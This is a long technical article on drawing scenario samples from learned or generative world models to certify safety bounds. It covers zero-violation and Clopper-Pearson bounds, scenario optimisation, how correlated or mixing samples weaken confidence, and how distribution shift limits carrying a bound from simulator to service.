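# Drawing scenario samples from learned and generative world models

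## The violation bound and the sampling it assumes

Scenario sampling is a method for checking the safety of a controller or an AI system. Engineers draw many versions of the system's environment at random, test the system in each, and use the number of failures to calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure. For example, suppose engineers have finished designing a controller for a delivery drone. They draw 1,375 environments with different winds, payloads and sensor faults, fly the drone in a simulation of each, and see no crash. If the draws were independent, they can conclude that the controller would crash in at most 1% of environments drawn in the same way, and this procedure gives a false conclusion at most one time in a million.

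A scenario is one sampled case, and a violation occurs when the system breaks its safety specification in a scenario. The violation probability is the chance that a new scenario produces a violation. The engineers can't observe this probability directly, so they use an upper limit, the violation bound ε (here 1%). The confidence error β (here one in a million) is the allowed chance that the bound is false because the sampled scenarios are unrepresentative. The scenarios come from a sampling distribution, and the bound applies only to that distribution. The safety claim, however, is usually about a target distribution, such as the conditions the drone will meet in service. This difference becomes especially important when the environments come from a neural network, a language model or a generative simulator.

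Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, build a check like this into the training of neural controllers for simulated robots. Each scenario consists of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, both drawn from a stated model of the environment. If verification finds scenarios in which the controller breaks its specification, training uses them to improve the controller. If it finds none, the method issues a certificate with the chosen ε and β. They write that their simulated humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state, but the certificate supports the somewhat weaker claim that a scenario drawn from the environment model has probability at most ε of including a fall.

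### World models, specifications and verifiers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of safety-critical AI should supply a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions. In the simplest case, it takes a state and an action and returns a probability distribution over next states and observations. The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The verifier is an algorithm that computes or estimates that number. A formal proof would be the strongest output, but the framework also accepts an upper bound on the probability of a violation, which scenario sampling provides.

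Dalrymple and colleagues propose checking the system against a distribution over world models, rather than only the best available one, and letting the guarantee weaken as the uncertainty grows. They point out that many machine learning methods are prone to being confidently wrong in novel situations. A controller may pass in the world model that fits the data best and fail in another that fits almost as well.

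The standard distribution for this purpose is the posterior, which follows from a prior and the observed data by Bayes' rule. For example, if an engineer initially considers a dry and a slippery road equally likely, and a test car skids with probability 0.2 on the dry road and 0.8 on the slippery one, then one observed skid raises the probability that the road is slippery from 0.5 to 0.8. For realistic world models the exact calculation is usually intractable, so practitioners sample from approximations. Dalrymple and colleagues expect some of these approximations to converge to the true posterior with more computation, but a check has to stop after a finite amount of it.

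### Two kinds of scenario

The word "scenario" has two different meanings. In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019), a scenario is a whole world model. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model with states, actions and transition probabilities. Here the transition probabilities depend on random parameters, such as the weather on the day of a drone's flight. Each draw of the parameters fixes one MDP, and a model-checking program then checks whether that MDP meets the specification, for instance that the probability of reaching a bad state stays below a threshold. In one small example, a single parameter is uniform between 0 and 1, and the specification holds only between 0.13 and 0.525 and above 0.89, so the violation probability is 0.495. The drone example has 2,500 random parameters, but the number of samples needed does not depend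 on the number of parameters or states.

In other work, a scenario is one trajectory inside a world, with its own starting conditions and chance events. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (2022) describes such a test on robots, in which the experimenters draw initial conditions and goals uniformly, record each robot's movement towards its goal for 30 seconds, and score the trajectory by how robustly it meets the specification.

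What a bound means depends on whether the samples are trajectories or world models. Suppose that 1% of sampled trajectories, each from a fresh world model, end in a crash. This could mean that the drone crashes on 1% of flights in every plausible world, or that it crashes on every flight in 1% of plausible worlds. We can distinguish these cases by sampling world models if the verifier can evaluate each one, but not by sampling single trajectories. If at most 1% of world models give a crash probability above 0.1%, the chance of a crash on a flight in a newly sampled world is at most about 1.1%, since the bad worlds contribute at most 1% and the rest at most 0.1%.

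Drawing a world model from the posterior and then a trajectory from that model gives one draw from the posterior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of a future observation averaged over the posterior. In the road example, the posterior predictive probability of another skid is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Sometimes the verifier cannot evaluate a sampled environment exactly because it can only observe trajectories there. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) treats this case. For each sampled environment, the method uses trajectories to learn intervals for the transition probabilities and derives a lower limit on the policy's performance. It then bounds the probability that the policy will perform below the smallest of these limits in the next environment. The final confidence error has to cover both the estimation within each environment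 and the sampling of environments.

### The bound when no scenario is a violation

Let p be the unknown violation probability of a fixed controller. One scenario passes with probability 1 − p, and N independent scenarios all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is larger than ε, this is smaller than (1 − ε)^N. The engineers therefore choose N so that

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β, or equivalently N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

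For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.000001, the quotient is 13.8155 / 0.01005 ≈ 1,374.6, which rounds up to the 1,375 draws in the drone example. Other values of ε and β need the following numbers of draws.

| Violation bound ε | β = one in a thousand | β = one in a million | β = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 135 | 270 | 405 |
| 1% | 688 | 1,375 | 2,062 |
| 0.1% | 6,905 | 13,809 | 20,713 |

Making the bound ten times tighter takes about ten times as many draws. Increasing the confidence takes far fewer extra draws. At ε = 1%, each thousandfold reduction in β adds fewer than 700. Users therefore often choose a β that is practically zero, and *Data-Driven Scenario Optimization for Automated Controller Tuning with Probabilistic Performance Guarantees* (2020) gives one in a million as a common default.

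The violation probability is the chance that the controller fails in a new scenario. The confidence error is the largest chance, over random draws of the test scenarios, that a controller with a violation probability above ε passes the test. It is not the probability that this particular controller is unsafe, which would require a prior over controllers. A controller that fails in just over 1% of environments passes a test of 1,375 draws about once in a million tries, while one that fails in 5% has a chance of roughly 2 in 10^31.

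The same arithmetic applies to real-world tests. Dalrymple and colleagues remark that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. If each mile is an independent scenario, the confidence error of that conclusion is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%. That is low enough to justify "probably", but a confidence error of 5% would take about three million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues also caution that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, in which case the recorded miles would no longer represent actual driving conditions.

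### When some scenarios are violations

A fixed controller can fail in a few scenarios and still earn a useful bound. If V of the N scenarios are violations, the Clopper-Pearson bound, named after the statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson, is the value of ε at which V or fewer violations would have probability exactly β:

C(N,0)(1 − ε)^N + C(N,1) ε (1 − ε)^(N−1) + … + C(N,V) ε^V (1 − ε)^(N−V) = β,

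where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. With V = 0 only the first term remains, and this is the zero-violation bound again. One crash in 1,375 draws, at β = one in a million, moves the bound from 1.00% to 1.21%. To allow for one crash and still claim 1%, the engineers need 1,661 draws. They must settle on that number beforehand, because a team that keeps adding scenarios until the result looks acceptable has a larger confidence error than the formula states.

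### Controllers optimised on the scenarios

Both formulas assume that the controller was chosen without using the scenarios. But engineers often use the scenarios to find the cheapest or fastest design that satisfies all of them. Such a design has no violations in the sample because it was selected to have none, so their absence is much weaker evidence than it would be for a design fixed in advance.

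The correction for convex problems comes from Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*. A problem is convex, roughly, when any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Let the design have d decision variables, and let it minimise a convex cost subject to all N scenarios. Then the probability that its violation probability exceeds ε is at most

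C(N,0)(1 − ε)^N + C(N,1) ε (1 − ε)^(N−1) + … + C(N,d−1) ε^(d−1) (1 − ε)^(N−d+1).

This is the Clopper-Pearson sum with d − 1 in place of V, so a design with ten variables and no violations in its own scenarios has the same bound as a fixed design with nine violations. For d = 10, ε = 1% and β = one in 100,000, Campi and Garatti calculate that 2,942 scenarios suffice, where an earlier bound required 8,675. A fixed design with no violations would need 1,146.

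One of their examples shows the effect of optimisation. It fits the strip of smallest vertical width that contains 1,650 points drawn in the plane from an unknown distribution. Three numbers describe the strip, so d = 3, and the strip contains at least 99% of the probability, with a confidence error of about one in 100,000. If the strip had been chosen before anyone saw the points, and all 1,650 had landed in it, the confidence error for the same claim would be about 6 in 100 million. The error is larger for the fitted strip because that strip is as narrow as the data permit, so new points fall outside it more easily.

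The proof depends on the decisive scenarios, those whose removal would change the optimum. A convex problem has at most d of them. Suppose that exactly d of the m scenarios are decisive, and let α be the violation probability of the resulting design. The design must also satisfy the other m − d scenarios, which happens with probability (1 − α)^(m−d) because they are independent and come from the distribution that defines α. Every group of d scenarios is equally likely to be the decisive one, and the probabilities of all the groups add up to one. This holds for every m only if a design determined by d scenarios alone has a violation probability of at most α with probability α^d. Integrating over α then gives the binomial sum. When fewer than d scenarios are decisive, the probability of exceeding a given violation level is no higher than this sum.

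This result does not cover neural networks, because training them is not a convex problem. For such designs, Garatti and Campi (2024), in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, replace the number of variables with an observed quantity called the complexity, which is the smallest number k of scenarios that would have led to the same design on their own. With N = 2,942, k = 10 and β = one in 100,000, their formula gives a violation bound of about 1.2%. That is not much worse than in the convex case, but finding a small k for a large network may be difficult. Garatti and Campi also showed, in *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach*, that k/N estimates the violation probability itself where the convex theory's regularity conditions hold, as the observed failure rate does for a fixed controller.

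When scenarios are easy to generate, the engineers have a simpler option. They can finish the design by any method, then draw new scenarios and apply the fixed-controller formula to those. If they test up to 100 candidate controllers this way and stop at the first one that passes, each test must use one hundredth of the total confidence error. At ε = 1% and a total confidence error of one in a million, this raises the number of draws per test from 1,375 to 1,833.

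### What "distribution-free" means

Writers on scenario methods call these bounds distribution-free, which means only that the user need not assume a shape for the sampling distribution. The distribution may be skewed, have many peaks or produce rare extremes, and the formula stays the same. In the zero-violation argument, the distribution matters only through the number p. The scenarios need not lie in a space where distances are defined, so a scenario can be a weather map or a computer program. The idea that a sample "fills up" the space of possibilities has no meaning in this theory, according to Garatti and Campi (2019) in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*.

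A distribution must nevertheless exist, and the argument uses it in three places:

- Writing one number p for every draw presupposes that all the draws come from the same distribution.
- Multiplying the N factors of 1 − p presupposes that the draws are independent. A sampler that returned one environment 1,375 times would have supplied a single test, and milder correlation does milder damage.
- Reading p as the risk in use presupposes that new cases will come from the distribution that generated the scenarios. If they come from elsewhere, the result remains true of the sampling distribution and may be false of the target.

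The same conditions appear in the proof for optimised designs, at the step with the factor (1 − α)^(m−d), and they are hard to meet in practice. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) observe in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that independence typically requires a separate run of the system for each sample, which is slow, costly and disruptive with real equipment. They therefore consider the approach suited mainly to simulators. Much of the appeal of learned world models is that they can produce thousands of runs at little expense. However, the simulator's draws then define the risk, so the simulator must be accurate for the bound to apply to the real system.

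### Three questions for every sampler

A recent controller shows how some of the conditions can hold while others fail. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) describes a controller that stores the prediction errors it makes in operation. At each step, the controller draws scenarios from this store and chooses actions that keep the system within its limits in all of them.

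If the store of errors is fixed, the distribution is well defined because every stored error is equally likely. In a second version of the method, new errors replace old ones during operation, and Zieglmeier and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover that version. Sampling from a language model raises the same difficulty if the user keeps rewording the prompt.

Successive prediction errors are correlated, so Zieglmeier and colleagues store only errors that are far enough apart in time to count as independent. Even without this precaution, scenarios drawn from a fixed store would be independent, because the controller picks from it at random. Such draws are conditionally independent, meaning that they are independent once something they share is held fixed. This may be a store of errors, a training set or a trained network. A bound computed from these draws holds for that particular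 store or network, including any mistakes it contains.

The certificate here covers errors drawn from the store, but an operator cares about the errors the plant will produce tomorrow, and the two distributions may differ. Spacing out the stored errors helps the certificate carry over to the plant but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Two measures describe how far a sampling distribution is from its target. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0.5 between a fair coin and a coin that always lands heads. Adding this distance to a violation bound gives a bound that holds for the target, though the distance is seldom known. KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of one distribution's probability to the other's, over draws from the first. It depends on which distribution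 the draws come from. The divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, when the draws come from the always-heads coin, but infinite when they come from the fair coin, which can land tails, an outcome with zero probability under the other coin. A simulator that never produces ice on the road similarly gives ice zero probability, so even a million draws without a violation contain no information about ice.

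## What dependence between samples does to the bound

If a faulty sampler in the drone example drew one environment at random and returned it 1,375 times, the drone would pass either every test or none. With a violation probability of p, the chance of seeing no violation would be 1 − p, not (1 − p)^1,375. A controller that crashes in half of all environments would pass every test half the time. One that crashes in just over 1% of them would pass every test about 99% of the time, so the true confidence error of a 1% bound would be 99%, although the formula gives one in a million. To keep the confidence error at one in a million with a single draw, the engineers would have to accept a violation bound of 99.9999%.

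Few samplers return exact copies. More often they return similar environments, because they draw on the same weather record or trained network, or because they make each environment by altering the last. How much this weakens the bound depends on how strongly violations are correlated across environments.

### Correlated violations

Give each scenario a score of 1 if it is a violation and 0 if it is not. The correlation ρ between the scores of two scenarios determines how often both are violations:

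P(both are violations) = p² + ρ p(1 − p).

At ρ = 0 the two violations are independent, and at ρ = 1 they always occur together. If p = 5% and ρ = 0.1, a violation in one scenario raises the probability of a violation in the other from 5% to 14.5%. ρ measures the correlation between violations, not the similarity between environments, so two environments with the same street map can have independent violations if crashes depend only on gusts of wind, which the sampler draws afresh each time.

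Survey statisticians deal with such correlation through the design effect. Suppose the scenarios come in clusters of size n, with correlation ρ within each cluster and independence between clusters. (The members of a deep ensemble, which are neural networks trained on the same data, may form a cluster in this sense.) The variance of the observed failure rate is then

1 + (n − 1)ρ

times as large as it would be for independent draws. Dividing the number of scenarios by this factor gives the effective sample size. With 275 clusters of five scenarios and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, and the 1,375 scenarios have an effective sample size of 982.

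The 982 is not valid in the zero-violation formula, because that formula requires the chance of seeing no violations, which depends on how the correlation arises as well as on the variance.

In the beta-binomial model, each cluster has its own violation probability, which follows a beta distribution with mean p. The two parameters of the beta distribution are a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ, and N scenarios from one cluster contain no violation with probability

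b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + N − 1)/(a + b + N − 1).

For p = 5% and ρ = 0.1, a is 0.45 and b is 8.55. The first scenario passes with probability 95%. After 99 passes, the hundredth passes with probability 99.6%, because a long run of passes is evidence that this cluster has a low violation probability. Multiplying all 100 of these probabilities gives about a 31% chance that every scenario passes, compared with 0.6% for independent draws.

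A different model with the same p and ρ gives a different answer. Suppose that 65.5% of clusters contain no violations, and that the violation probability in the other 34.5% is 14.5%. A cluster with no violations passes every test, no matter how many scenarios the engineers draw from it.

| Source of the scenarios, with p = 5% | No violation in 100 | No violation in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.6% | 5 in 10^23 |
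| One beta-binomial cluster, ρ = 0.1 | 31% | 12% |
| One cluster from the two-type model, ρ = 0.1 | 66% | 66% |
| Independent formula with the effective sample size, ρ = 0.1 | 62% | 60% |
| Identical copies | 95% | 95% |

The effective sample size therefore gives too high a figure for the beta-binomial cluster and too low a figure for the two-type cluster. Cantelli's inequality is a valid way to turn a variance into a limit on this chance, but for 100 scenarios it gives only 67%.

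The shortcut is far less accurate at the small confidence errors that engineers prefer. If 1,595 scenarios form a single cluster with ρ = 0.0001, their effective sample size is just over 1,375, so the shortcut would certify a 1% bound with a confidence error of one in a million. In a two-type model with this correlation, a controller with a violation probability of 1% passes about 0.98% of the time, nearly 10,000 times as often as the shortcut implies. Engineers would hardly notice such a correlation, since it raises the probability of a second violation from 1% to only 1.01%.

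The shortcut does much less harm when there are many small clusters and violations within each are rare, provided that the engineers know ρ. If they don't, they can count clusters instead of scenarios. A cluster is free of violations with probability at most 1 − p, whatever the correlation inside it, so 275 independent clusters without a violation give an upper bound of 4.9% on p at a confidence error of one in a million. The effective sample size of 982 would give 1.4%.

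Dependence between samples can also make a test more likely to find violations. If a list of 1,000 environments contains 50 violations and the engineers draw 100 environments without replacement, they see no violation 0.45% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they put each environment back. A tester may also create negative correlation deliberately by mixing stressful cases with easy ones. However, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that the possibility of negative correlation has no apparent effect on an assessor's conservative confidence in the software. As passes accumulate, they become evidence against negative correlation, while positive correlation remains a possible explanation for them.

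### Draws that share a cause

In both cluster models, the scenarios are conditionally independent given the violation probability of their cluster. De Finetti's theorem shows that any infinite sequence of draws has a similar structure if every reordering of it is equally probable. Such a sequence is a mixture of independent sequences, each with its own distribution, and chance selects one of them at the start.

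Let Q be the violation probability once the common cause is fixed. The average of Q over the possible causes is p, and the chance of no violation in N draws is the average of (1 − Q)^N. For N > 1, this chance is greater than (1 − p)^N unless Q is constant. The ordinary argument still applies for any fixed cause, so the violation bound is valid, but for Q rather than p.

For example, suppose engineers train a simulator on flight records, and the result depends on the random start of training. In 90% of training runs, the simulator never produces the gusts that bring the drone down, so Q = 0. In the other 10%, it produces them often, and the drone crashes in 20% of scenarios. The average over training runs, p, is therefore 2%. The engineers train one simulator, draw 1,375 scenarios and see no crash, as they will 90% of the time. They can correctly conclude that Q is at most 1% for their simulator,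 but they would be wrong to conclude the same about p, and no number of further scenarios from that simulator would reveal the mistake.

Bounding p requires sampling the simulators as well as the scenarios, because scenarios drawn from one simulator share its training. Training a new simulator for every scenario would make the draws fully independent, but it would take 1,375 training runs. Testing many scenarios in each of ten simulators would take only ten runs, but there is a 35% chance that all ten simulators would be of the crash-free kind. Language models raise the same problem, since one model's outputs also share its training.

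Learning theorists have made the same distinction. In the annotated bibliography *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data*, Shalizi (2009) describes how Vladimir Pestov obtained guarantees for exchangeable data by requiring accuracy only on the mixture component that produced the sample. The idea extends to sequences in which order matters, as long as they are stationary, meaning that their probabilities don't change when the sequence is shifted in time. McDonald and Shalizi (2011) explain in *Rademacher Complexity of Stationary Sequences* that every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones, in which long-run averages settle at the true expectation. Each run comes from just one component, so a user learns nothing about the others from a single long run and can discover them only through separate runs.

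The shared cause may also lie in the test itself. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who wants to be confident that a safety-critical system fails on at most one demand in 10,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, every failure-free test raises that confidence. An assessor who doubts this has to consider that the test cases may be unrepresentatively easy, or that the program that judges the results may be missing failures.

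A possible fault in the crash detector limits how much confidence passing tests can give. Suppose a controller is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to crash in 5% of scenarios, and there is a 1% chance that the detector doesn't work. A long run of passes practically rules out the unsafe controller if the detector works, but if it doesn't, either controller passes every test. The probability that the controller is unsafe therefore never falls below 0.005/0.505, or about 1%, however many tests it passes. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* reports a worse case, in which additional failure-free tests don't raise the assessor's conservative confidence at all.

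### Sequences whose memory fades

In many samplers, each draw depends on the one before, but the influence fades with time. Draws far enough apart are therefore nearly independent, and total variation distance can quantify the error from treating them as exactly independent.

Dependence between samples leaves the violation bound ε unchanged but increases the confidence error from β to β + η. Here β is the confidence error for independent draws, and η is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the N draws and that of N independent draws from the same sampling distribution. The probability of seeing no violation in N draws differs by at most η between these two distributions, so a controller with a violation probability above ε passes with probability at most β + η.

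For a stationary sequence, η has a limit in terms of the β-mixing coefficient, written b(k) here because β already denotes the confidence error. *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method with Dependent Data* (2024) gives the usual definition, which compares the distribution of everything from k steps ahead onwards with and without knowledge of the past. The coefficient b(k) is the total variation distance between these two distributions, averaged over possible pasts. The sequence is β-mixing if b(k) falls to zero as k grows.

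Now suppose the engineers keep only every k-th draw until they have N of them. Replace the last one with an independent draw from the same distribution. This changes the probability of any event by at most b(k), because the last draw comes k steps after all the others. Replace the one before it in the same way, and continue to the second. After N − 1 replacements all the draws are independent, so

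η ≤ (N − 1) b(k).

The argument is a simple form of one that Bin Yu published in 1994. Yu divided a dependent sequence into almost independent blocks, and, as *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) recounts, the number of blocks then serves as the sample size. Barrera and Gobet (*Generalization bounds for nonparametric regression with β-mixing samples*, 2021) use a related device called coupling, which pairs the dependent sequence with an independent one that rarely differs from it. This lets them extend a family of bounds from independent data to dependent data, with an added error that depends on the mixing coefficients. Their motive was a problem in financial risk, where independent sampling of rare events was so inefficient that practitioners had turned to Markov chains.

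Because the rule multiplies b(k) by N − 1, b(k) must be very small for the bound to be useful. With N = 1,000 and b(k) = 0.001, the limit on η is 0.999, so the confidence error could be almost 1 and the bound guarantees almost nothing. If b(k) is one in a million, the added error is about 0.001. That is acceptable for a target confidence error of 1%, but a thousand times too large for a target of one in a million.

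For many Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the present one, b(k) shrinks geometrically. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty* gives an upper limit of the form C|λ|^k, where C is a constant and λ is the eigenvalue of the chain's transition matrix other than 1. A modest gap between draws therefore makes the coefficient small if λ is not too close to 1. Suppose a sampler repeats its previous environment with probability 0.9 and otherwise draws a fresh one, from a range so large that chance repeats never occur. Its mixing coefficient is b(k) = 0.9^k. To certify a 1% bound at a total confidence error of one in a million, the engineers can allow half of the error for sampling and half for dependence. They then need 1,444 draws with b(k) below about 3.5 in 10 billion, which requires a gap of 207 steps between draws and a run of about 299,000 steps.

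The general rule is cautious for this sampler, whose exact chance of no violation in N consecutive draws is (1 − p)(1 − 0.1p)^(N−1). With p = 1% and N = 1,375, that chance is 25%, compared with one in a million if the draws were independent. It falls to one in a million after 13,800 consecutive draws, without thinning. The general rule requires more than twenty times as many steps because it has to cover every sequence with the same mixing coefficients, including some in which the dependence raises the chance of seeing no violation even more.

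Engineers can use the exact calculation only if they know how the sampler works, and the general rule only if they know b(k). *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* notes that mixing is hard to establish even for chains with finitely many states, because the available estimates of the mixing time need a sample whose size depends on the mixing time itself. For continuous state spaces, it says that users can only make educated guesses. Engineers often rely on such a guess when they choose a Markov chain's burn-in (how many early states to discard) and thinning (how many states to skip between draws).

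Separate runs avoid the dependence. *Sample Average Approximation for Stochastic Optimization with Dependent Data* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) discusses the multiple replication approach, in which the user starts a new run for each draw and keeps only its last state. If the starting points are independent too, then η = 0. Wang and colleagues object that this wastes all the earlier states, and that a short run may end in a distribution far from the intended one. The bound therefore holds only for the distribution that a run of that length produces.

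### A claim that the bounds hold unchanged

All these corrections would be unnecessary if a more ambitious result were true. Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, argues that the usual guarantees built on a quantity called the VC dimension need no change at all when the draws depend on one another. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures the flexibility of a family of designs. It is the largest number of scenarios on which the family can produce every possible pattern of passes and violations. For a design that satisfies all N scenarios, Lauer gives the sufficient sample size

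N = (5/ε) × (d ln(40/ε) + ln(4/β)),

where d is the VC dimension. The theorem requires the scenarios to be stationary but places no limit on the dependence between them.

Identical copies of one draw are stationary, and they are a counterexample to the theorem. Suppose the engineers have two controllers. The cheap one crashes whenever there is ice, which occurs in 20% of environments, and the expensive one never crashes. The engineers choose the cheapest controller with no violation in the sample, and one always exists because the expensive controller never crashes. The VC dimension of this family is 1, and for ε = 10% and β = 1% the formula requires 600 scenarios. If all 600 are copies of one draw, there is an 80% probability that they contain no ice. The engineers then choose the cheap controller, whose violation probability is 20%, twice the bound. Under the theorem, the probability of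 exceeding the bound should be at most 1%.

The mistake is in a step called symmetrisation. The standard proof introduces a second sample, the ghost sample, with the same distribution as the real one. If a controller does much worse in general than on the real sample, it will probably also do worse on the ghost sample than on the real one. The next step is to toss a coin for each position in the list and swap the real and ghost scenarios there if it lands heads. When the draws are independent, the swaps don't change the joint distribution of the two samples, and the randomness of the coin tosses is enough to make a large gap in the controller's performance between the samples unlikely.

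Lauer draws the ghost scenarios independently of one another and of the real ones. The real and ghost scenarios at any single position are interchangeable, but the proof needs to swap many positions at once, and this changes the joint distribution when the real scenarios are dependent. In the example, the real sample may consist of 600 environments without ice, while the ghost sample contains about 120 with ice. The cheap controller's failure rates on the two samples then differ by 20 percentage points. After random swaps, each sample contains about 60 icy environments and the gap almost disappears. The proof treats the gaps before and after swapping as if they had the same distribution.

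A second set of bounds in the same preprint relies on an inequality for functions that change little when one input changes. For independent draws, such a function stays close to its average. Lauer's proof for dependent draws replaces one draw with a fixed value and assumes that this removes its influence, although the later draws still depend on it. Copies again give a counterexample. Each score contributes only 1/N to the observed failure rate, but when all the draws are copies of one another, the rate is always 0 or 1. *Rademacher Learning Rates for Iterated Random Functions* (Sandrić, 2025) derives an inequality of this type that accounts for later draws in Markov chains where the effect of a change shrinks at each step by an average factor ℓ below 1. The total effect is then at most 1 + ℓ + ℓ² + … = 1/(1 − ℓ), and N(1 − ℓ)² replaces N in the exponent, which is N/100 for ℓ = 0.9.

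Lauer wanted to avoid mixing conditions because the usual mixing bounds apply only when the confidence error exceeds a term that grows with the number of blocks, which can rule out the one-in-a-billion levels used in scenario optimisation. The copies show that this limitation isn't always due to a loose proof, because dependence can make such levels unattainable. Lauer acknowledges that the method doesn't extend to the binomial formula for convex problems. The French archive HAL lists a single version of the preprint, dated 20 March 2023, and no correction or withdrawal. Lauer's more recent work on dynamical models uses blocks and spaced points again.

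McDonald and Shalizi had already warned in 2011 that an independent copy of a time series lacks the symmetry that the proof needs. They instead use a tangent sequence, in which each substitute draw depends on the real draws before it. They state that the usual bound in terms of Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of rules can fit random noise, holds for every stationary and ergodic sequence. This claim is false for a similar reason. A sampler that repeats its last environment with probability 0.999999 is stationary and ergodic, but 600 consecutive draws are identical with probability above 99.9%. For the two controllers, the largest amount by which violation probability exceeds the observed failure rate averages about 16 percentage points, while the usual bound allows less than one. The proof assumes that the average over the tangent draws, given the real draws, equals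 the long-run failure rate, but the tangent draws almost always repeat the current environment.

A weaker result holds for all ergodic sequences, with no mixing condition. As Shalizi notes, Terrence Adams and Andrew Nobel proved in 2010 that a finite VC dimension is enough for observed failure rates to converge to the true ones for the whole family of designs at once. But the convergence may be arbitrarily slow, so the engineers can't use the theorem to work out how many scenarios to draw.

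## What missing coverage does to the bound

Independent draws give a valid bound for the distribution they come from, even if that distribution differs from the one in service. Suppose a simulator of the drone's environment never produces freezing rain, while 5% of flights in service meet it and the drone always crashes in it. The engineers draw 13,809 independent scenarios, see no crash, and conclude, with a confidence error of one in a million, that the violation probability is at most 0.1%. This bound holds for the simulator, but in service the drone crashes on at least 5% of flights. Drawing 138,149 scenarios without a crash would lower the bound to 0.01% but would not change the crash rate in service.

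To make a claim about service, engineers therefore need to know something about how the two distributions differ. Let p and t be the violation probabilities under the sampling and target distributions. The gap may add to the bound or multiply it, depending on what the engineers know. *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (2025) draws this distinction for prediction errors.

### Four ways to carry the bound across

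Each calculation below starts from p ≤ 0.1% and uses one fact about the gap. If the engineers know that fact for certain, the confidence error stays the same. If they estimate it from real observations, they have to add the estimate's own confidence error.

Suppose they know that the total variation distance is at most 0.02. A violation is a single event, so its probability can differ by no more than this between the two distributions:

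t ≤ p + 0.02,

which gives 2.1%. The full two percentage points may fall on violations, as they would if the simulator left out a kind of weather that occurs on 2% of flights and always brings the drone down. Readers of the literature should check the definition, because *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* and Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, omit a factor of one half. A distance of 0.04 in their units is 0.02 here.

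Now suppose that no scenario is more than c times as likely in service as in the simulator. The ratio of the two likelihoods is the density ratio r. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, start from the identity that an average over the target equals an average over the sampling distribution with each scenario weighted by r. Applied to violations, it gives

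t = average of r × (1 if the scenario is a violation, otherwise 0) ≤ c × p.

With c = 10, the bound is 1%. Only the ratio of real to simulated probability on violations matters. If the drone crashes only in storms, and the simulator produces every kind of storm five times as often as the real climate does, the bound falls to 0.02%.

A limit on the KL divergence from the target to the sampling distribution also works, by way of a result called the data processing inequality. It states that two distributions cannot move further apart in KL divergence when someone discards information. Here the engineers discard everything about a scenario except whether it was a violation. That leaves two biased coins, with probabilities t and p, whose divergence is at most the original limit κ:

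t ln(t/p) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − p)) ≤ κ.

For p = 0.1% and κ = 0.1 nats, the largest t that satisfies this is about 3.7%. Pinsker's inequality is more commonly used, and it limits the total variation distance to at most the square root of κ/2. That limit is 0.22 here, which gives a bound of 22.5%, so solving the equation for the two coins is well worth doing for the tighter bound.

Finally, suppose that a share m of the target lies where the generator never goes, and that the generator is accurate everywhere else. In the worst case every scenario in the missing region is a violation, so

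t ≤ (1 − m)p + m.

With m = 5%, the bound is about 5.1%. If the generator is also inaccurate in the region it covers, but the density ratio there is at most 10, the bound becomes 10 × 0.1% + 5% = 6%.

The four bounds respond differently to more simulation. The last column of this table shows the effect of ten times as many draws, again without a violation.

| What the engineers know about the gap | Bound for the target if p ≤ 0.1% | Bound for the target if p ≤ 0.01% |
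|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance of at most 0.02 | 2.1% | 2.01% |
| Density ratio of at most 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| KL(target, sampler) of at most 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Missing share of 5% | 5.1% | 5.01% |

With a capped density ratio, each extra draw lowers the bound by the same proportion as it would for the simulator itself. With a known total variation distance or missing share, extra draws soon barely lower the bound. The KL bound goes to zero, but so slowly that 13.8 billion draws without a violation would only bring it down to about 0.7%.

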